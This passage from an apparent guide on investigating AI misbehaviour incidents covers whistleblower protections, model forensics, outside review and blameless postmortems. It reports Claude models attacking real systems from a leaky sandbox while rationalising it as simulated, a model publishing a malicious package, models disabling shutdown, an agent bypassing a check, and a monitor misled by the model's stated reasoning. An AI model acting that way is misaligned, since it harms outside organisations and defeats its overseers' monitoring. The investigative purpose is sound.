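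If a dispute reaches court, the employee has to show that the disclosure probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have imposed the same punishment anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors every quarter, withholding from each director any report that accuses them.

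The protection has large gaps. It covers only employees whose work concerns the risk of critical safety incidents, though California's general whistleblower law still protects others who report violations. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that outside evaluators aren't protected from retaliation, and that the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion is high. An employee who knew that OpenAI hadn't told Australia about the Medicare access would have struggled to meet that threshold, and SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to tell Australia.

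The RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers, so employees in New York have to rely on the state's general labour law. The EU code lists not retaliating against whistleblowers as a sign of a healthy risk culture. The experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter thought existing legal protections were too limited and asked the AI Office to set up its own channel for whistleblowers.

A lab can close most of these gaps through its own contracts, by promising not to retaliate against any employee, contractor or outside evaluator who reports a misbehaviour incident in good faith to a regulator or an affected organization, however small the harm. During an incident, anyone who thinks the commander is wrongly withholding a notice should be able to call a named member of the board's independent committee. That member's number should be on the same printed list as the out-of-band contacts.

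## Finding the cause and reviewing the response

A lab usually has to tell victims and the public about an incident before it understands the cause. When Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that Claude models had broken into real systems from a misconfigured test environment, it described the incident as closer to an operational failure and said the models seemed to believe that everything they reached was part of a simulation. By early September, Anthropic still blamed the misconfiguration, but it had also found that the models reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It regretted making strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they wrote.

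An investigation has to answer three separate questions: how the model was able to act, why it acted, and why people responded as they did. Anthropic's July account was right about how the models reached the internet, but their access couldn't explain why they attacked what they found there. Proper isolation would probably have prevented all of these incidents, but the models would still have had the same tendencies the next time a sandbox failed.

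### How the models were able to act

Engineers can usually find the cause of an incident from settings, logs and network records. The same outside company built the tests in all four incidents that Anthropic now knows of. Each test asked a model to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret text, but none of the prompts listed the systems the model was allowed to attack. Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

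Smaller faults made things worse. In one test, the target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model looked for it on the internet. In another, an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried to give up, but the command for ending the task didn't work. During the run, the model tried to give up seven more times and also broke into another organization's machine.

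Investigators can also run the lab's other safeguards over the saved transcripts to see which would have helped and which need fixing. Anthropic did this for the three incidents it studied in depth. The filters it uses for customers would have blocked all three. A monitor that reads transcripts afterwards would probably have missed the worst one, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions with the reasoning included and about 50% without it.

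### How many incidents there were

An explanation that fits one incident may not fit the others, so investigators need to find as many incidents as they can. For its July review of about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic used agents to search for tests with internet access, but the agents missed some. Staff found the missing transcripts in August while preparing material for METR, including the Opus 4.6 incident from January.

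Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. Software first looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

This was a much better design, because it didn't depend on staff knowing which tests had internet access. But finding the four known incidents again is a fairly easy test for a search that Anthropic designed after studying them. Planting invented incidents of other kinds among the transcripts would show more clearly what the search misses. The reviewing model should also read some transcripts without the chain of thought, since a similar monitor had accepted the suspect model's excuses. A search for internet access also won't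 find an agent that misbehaved entirely inside the company.

### How model forensics works

Model forensics is the investigation of why a model took a harmful action. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, distinguishes mistakes, in which a model causes harm without realizing it, from misalignment, in which it knows that it is violating the user's intent and does so anyway. The difference affects the remedy. Clearer instructions may be enough for a confused model, but a model deliberately evading oversight will probably find a way round a simple filter.

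The essay lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a more innocent explanation. In one, models solving maths problems disabled the mechanism that would shut them down, even when instructed not to. This looked like self-preservation, but it stopped when researchers made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems.

Investigators start by reading the chain of thought for possible explanations. They then restore the situation just before the harmful action, change one feature of it, and run the model many times from that point. If the model takes the action much less often after the change, that feature probably contributed.

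Investigators need many runs because a model can behave differently each time it faces the same situation. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) cites work that treats this as a fundamental limit on reconstructing what an agent did. In one of the Anthropic incidents, a single run made an internal research model's judgement look better than it was. The model stopped attacking when it recognized the name of a real company, but when Anthropic reran it from that moment, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

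A good explanation also makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a test of the model Kimi K2 Thinking on a small programming job. An automatic check blocked the job until the model had fixed many existing errors, and in 13% of runs the model bypassed the check. If it was avoiding work, it should have bypassed the check less often when there were fewer errors, and it did. If it had misunderstood the request, it should sometimes have recommended leaving the errors alone when researchers described the situation as someone else's, but it never did. It also didn't choose a less thorough review after cheating. The essay concludes that the model was lazy and finds no substantial evidence of misalignment, but warns that the model may have recognized the test.

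### Confusion or knowing disregard: an example

Suppose an agent copying files between servers has been told to leave "system settings" alone, but it switches off a safety monitor that is slowing the copying down. Investigators want to know whether it misunderstood the rule or ignored it, so they run the agent in different versions of the situation, 200 times each. All figures are illustrative.

| What investigators do | Expected if the agent was confused | Expected if it knew and went ahead | Result |
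|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | – | – | 40 of 200 runs switch off the monitor (20%) |
| Add that the rule covers this monitor | Close to zero | Little change | 34 of 200 (17%) |
| Read the reasoning in those 34 runs | Few mention that the rule applies | Many mention it | 29 of 34 |
| Restore the original wording, but stop the monitor slowing the job | Large fall | Large fall | 6 of 200 (3%) |

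The clearer rule is the most useful test. The drop from 20% to 17% could easily be chance, since the margin of error on the difference is about 8 percentage points. Even at the edge of that margin, clarifying the rule would have prevented only about half the cases, so confusion can't be the main explanation. The reasoning in the 29 runs is also direct evidence that the agent understood the rule and broke it.

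If the agent leaves a faster monitor on, that shows it wanted to finish sooner. It doesn't show whether the agent understood the rule, because an agent that misunderstood the rule would also have less reason to switch off a monitor that didn't slow it down. Investigators can easily mistake this evidence of motive for evidence that the agent knew the rule.

They should also add an irrelevant sentence to the instructions in another 200 runs, to check whether extra text alone changes the rate. To tell whether the clearer rule helped slightly, they will need many more runs. Reliably detecting a true fall from 20% to 17% takes about 2,600 runs of each version.

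### What the reruns showed about Claude

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was almost the same as its fictional target's, and it recognized in its reasoning that the company was real. When Anthropic reran the model from that part of the transcript, it acted against the company in 69% of runs. Adding a record showing that the business was several years old barely changed the rate, which was 67%. A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining actions only read data. An explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 therefore seems to have mistakenly believed that it was allowed to attack. It was still reckless, because it questioned that permission in only 1.5% of reruns.

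The case of Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package, is more worrying. The model wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation. Anthropic reran the episode from the point where the model was about to commit to the plan, adding signs that the internet was real. These signs raised the share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without them. Only an unambiguous statement that it had reached the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route.

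The evidence is mixed on whether Mythos 5 knowingly disregarded signs that the systems were real. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized about 1% as real. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was aware of misleading anyone, and it calls the behaviour biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

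The line between a mistake and misalignment isn't always clear. A model that regularly persuades itself that the rules don't apply can do as much harm as one that knowingly breaks them. Clearer rules may also lose their effect over a long run. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it came last in the model's context, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. The original runs lasted 10 to 34 hours.

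Investigators can also examine a model's internal activity. Anthropic did this with software that describes the activity in ordinary language. Mythos 5 called its environment simulated in 234 actions, and in 44 of them (19%) the software produced a description suggesting that the environment was real. Such software can produce false descriptions, so Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. It justifies more tests, but not the conclusion that the model was lying.

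The reruns have weaknesses too. They started partway through transcripts in which the models had often already misbehaved, and AI models graded the results. In the longer reruns, another Claude model simulated the replies from the computers under attack. The differences between versions are therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

### Tracing the behaviour to training

Anthropic searched its training records and found no single cause. In roughly 2–3% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model showed mild biased reasoning, such as arguing that a shortcut was technically within the rules. This didn't become more common during training, so the rewards don't seem to have taught it directly. In about 0.025% of episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest actions on the grounds that a website or application was simulated. That was true in training, which may have encouraged models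 to assume it elsewhere.

Experiments that change a model's training are more informative than searches. Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed environments in which models had cheated or could cheat, then tested it in a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face. The model attacked in 38% of runs, while eight of the company's production models never did. The experiment shows that flawed training can produce this behaviour, but not that it caused the attack in July.

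The most revealing finding concerns Anthropic's decision to leave some early training environments out of the released Mythos 5. These environments rewarded a model for accepting that a task was impossible. Anthropic trained one version with them and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the normal variation between runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version. It later compared the released model with a checkpoint trained on more environments of this kind. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, the checkpoint averaged about 2.8 and the released model 4.1. Anthropic now considers leaving the environments out a mistake.

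### Outside investigations

A lab that investigates itself chooses which records to search and which explanations to test. On 28 July 2026, METR proposed that companies systematically track misbehaviour incidents and have independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the investigators would establish what the agents did, whether they deceived people or worked together, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. They would also look for causes in training and judge whether the company's planned fixes address them. METR also suggested shorter initial investigations to provide basic facts sooner.

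The table compares this proposal with the terms METR has had since.

| | METR's proposal | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site, over three visits | Eight weeks, which both sides can agree to extend |
| Records | Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts and the main message board | Transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents |
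| Models | Run every model involved | No access to the main model | Not published |
| Staff | Interviews | Conversations with nine researchers | Employees may share confidential information |
| Training | Search the data, and ideally test the effect of removing parts of it | Out of scope | Not published |

At OpenAI, the agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the May warnings and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The investigators had seven questions. Six were close to METR's proposal, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the hacking test itself had contributed. The company's response was out of scope, so no outsider examined why staff let the test continue in June or restarted it in July.

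OpenAI could also redact any non-public information, although METR kept the right to describe the general scope and terms. Greenblatt reports that the private version had over 100 excerpts from the agents' chains of thought, and that OpenAI limited the public version to 30. METR paraphrased some of the others. METR states at the start of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. Readers can see that METR checked, but they have to trust its judgement of what was important.

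Critics want investigators who don't need the company's permission. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, who argue that no US government agency has both the authority and the expertise to investigate such an incident. They propose a federal body modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air crashes. It could compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and bring in outside experts such as METR. To protect companies, it would open an investigation only after specified triggers and limit it to the incident. MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* describes a coalition's similar call for an independent government investigation. Platformer points out that OpenAI didn't have to publish as much detail as it did.

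METR accepted limited terms partly because it relies on good relationships with companies. Greenblatt writes that the investigators knew they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this influenced their drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. They also thought it was valuable to start while OpenAI was still investigating, and praised the company for sharing more data when they asked.

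This was a reasonable choice, since refusing would probably have left the public with only OpenAI's account. METR's findings also corrected the company's early explanation of the agents' goals. But the critics are right that it's a poor permanent arrangement, because a company can withdraw its cooperation when the findings are most embarrassing. An agency with legal powers would still need the lab's help to run the model and interpret its records, much as the NTSB relies on manufacturers' engineers, but the lab couldn't refuse to give it.

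The Anthropic investigation should test whether a longer voluntary arrangement can produce a deeper review. Anthropic had signed the agreement by early September, and eight weeks from then would have ended in early November. As of 23 November, METR's list of publications, *Updates*, included no report on the incidents. Neither side has announced when the work began or whether they extended it, so the missing report doesn't by itself suggest a problem.

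### Reviewing people's decisions without blame

A blameless postmortem looks for the conditions that led people to act as they did, rather than for someone to punish. Google's book on site reliability engineering recommends assuming that everyone involved meant well and did the right thing with the information they had. An engineer who expects to lose a job over a mistake has good reason to leave it out of the account, and the next engineer will then make the same mistake under the same conditions.

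A blameless review of OpenAI's decision on 27 June to let its hacking test continue, for example, would ask the on-call staff what the alert showed, whether they thought they could stop the test, whom they expected to tell, and what they feared would happen if they stopped it unnecessarily. "They should have been more careful" wouldn't be an acceptable finding, because it gives the lab nothing to change. Reviewers should interview the staff separately within a week, before they read one another's accounts.

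Reviewers shouldn't extend the assumption of good intentions to the model. If they ask why an action made sense to it, they can easily accept its stated reasons, as Anthropic did in July. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about possible harm, the model acknowledged it in 13% of answers, but in 27% when the question came as a private note that operators wouldn't read. Investigators should therefore test what a model tells them in an interview and vary how they ask.

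Reviewers can also go wrong by blaming only the model. Its bad behaviour doesn't explain why nobody had listed the permitted targets or stopped a run that lasted more than a day.

Blameless reviews are also less suited to deliberate choices by powerful people than to slips, such as an engineer misreading an alert at night. A manager who releases a model despite a warning has made a trade-off, perhaps to meet a launch date, and may also control the reviewers' budgets. If the reviewers attribute everything to "the system", that manager never has to explain the choice.

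Anthropic's account of the Mythos 5 release is a good example of how to describe such a choice. It explains what staff knew, why they preferred one version and why the company now thinks they were wrong, without naming anyone. Anthropic also says it won't accept this kind of compromise as it trains more powerful models. That promise will be hard to keep without a rule, because another usable model will score slightly worse and the difference could be chance. A lab could require more tests until it can tell whether the difference is real, and allow exceptions only with written approval from an executive outside the product team.

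For every major decision, the review should identify the role that made it, the alternatives and any commercial pressure. The chair should come from outside the reporting line of the managers involved, and the board's safety committee should receive the report unedited. A separate disciplinary process should deal with anyone who hid evidence, punished someone for raising a concern or knowingly overrode a stop. The reviewers shouldn't run that process, or people will stop talking to them.

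### A template for the review

The written review can have six parts:

- a timeline, with a source for each entry
- how the model was able to act
- why the model acted, with the evidence for and against each explanation
- why people responded as they did, including what they knew at the time
- what remains unknown, and who is still investigating it
- the fixes, each with an owner, a deadline and a test.

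The lab might allow two weeks to establish the timeline and technical faults, 30 days to review people's decisions, and eight weeks to investigate the model's behaviour. It should issue each part of the review when that part is ready. The fixes below draw on the incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI, but their owners, deadlines and passing standards are illustrative. Deadlines run from the end of containment.

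| Finding | Fix | Owner | Deadline | Proof that it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A test had internet access by mistake. | Check isolation before every run | Head of evaluation infrastructure | 7 days | Another team secretly opens a connection in 20 test environments, and the check blocks all 20 runs. |
| An agent couldn't abandon an impossible task. | Provide a working way to stop, without penalty | Head of evaluations | 14 days | In 300 runs of impossible tasks, no agent acts outside the permitted scope. |
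| The search missed relevant transcripts. | Select transcripts from network records | Evidence lead | 14 days | An outside reviewer draws 200 runs from the network records and finds all of them in the search. |
| A monitor believed the model's excuses. | Add a monitor that sees only actions and results | Head of monitoring | 30 days | It catches at least 45 of 50 planted incidents without exceeding an agreed number of false alarms. |
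| Staff explained an alert but didn't stop the test. | Pause unless the alert is false | Head of incident response | 30 days | In three unannounced drills, the people on call pause the test within 30 minutes. |
| The lab released a version with a worse alignment score. | Require written approval from outside the product team | Chief executive | Before the next release | An auditor checks the next three releases and finds either no decline or a signed exception. |
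| The model explained away evidence of real harm. | Change its training | Head of alignment | Before the next release | The rate falls below a limit set in advance, in scenarios the training team hasn't seen. |

Someone other than the owner should run each test and record the result. The statement "We have updated the guidance" shows only that someone wrote something, so it does not count as proof. If a fix fails its test or misses its deadline, the work that depends on it should stay paused, and the executive sponsor should hear about it that week. Anthropic used similar rules when it required every repaired training environment to pass a new certification before returning to use, and when it set exit criteria for teams it had moved to security work.

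A change to the model's training is the hardest fix to verify. Anthropic built a simulated version of the hacking test, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs and two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. The newer models acted harmfully only when they had correctly stated that the environment was simulated, so nobody can be sure how they would behave on the real internet. The lab should repeat these tests with each new model and keep the stronger sandbox even when a model passes.
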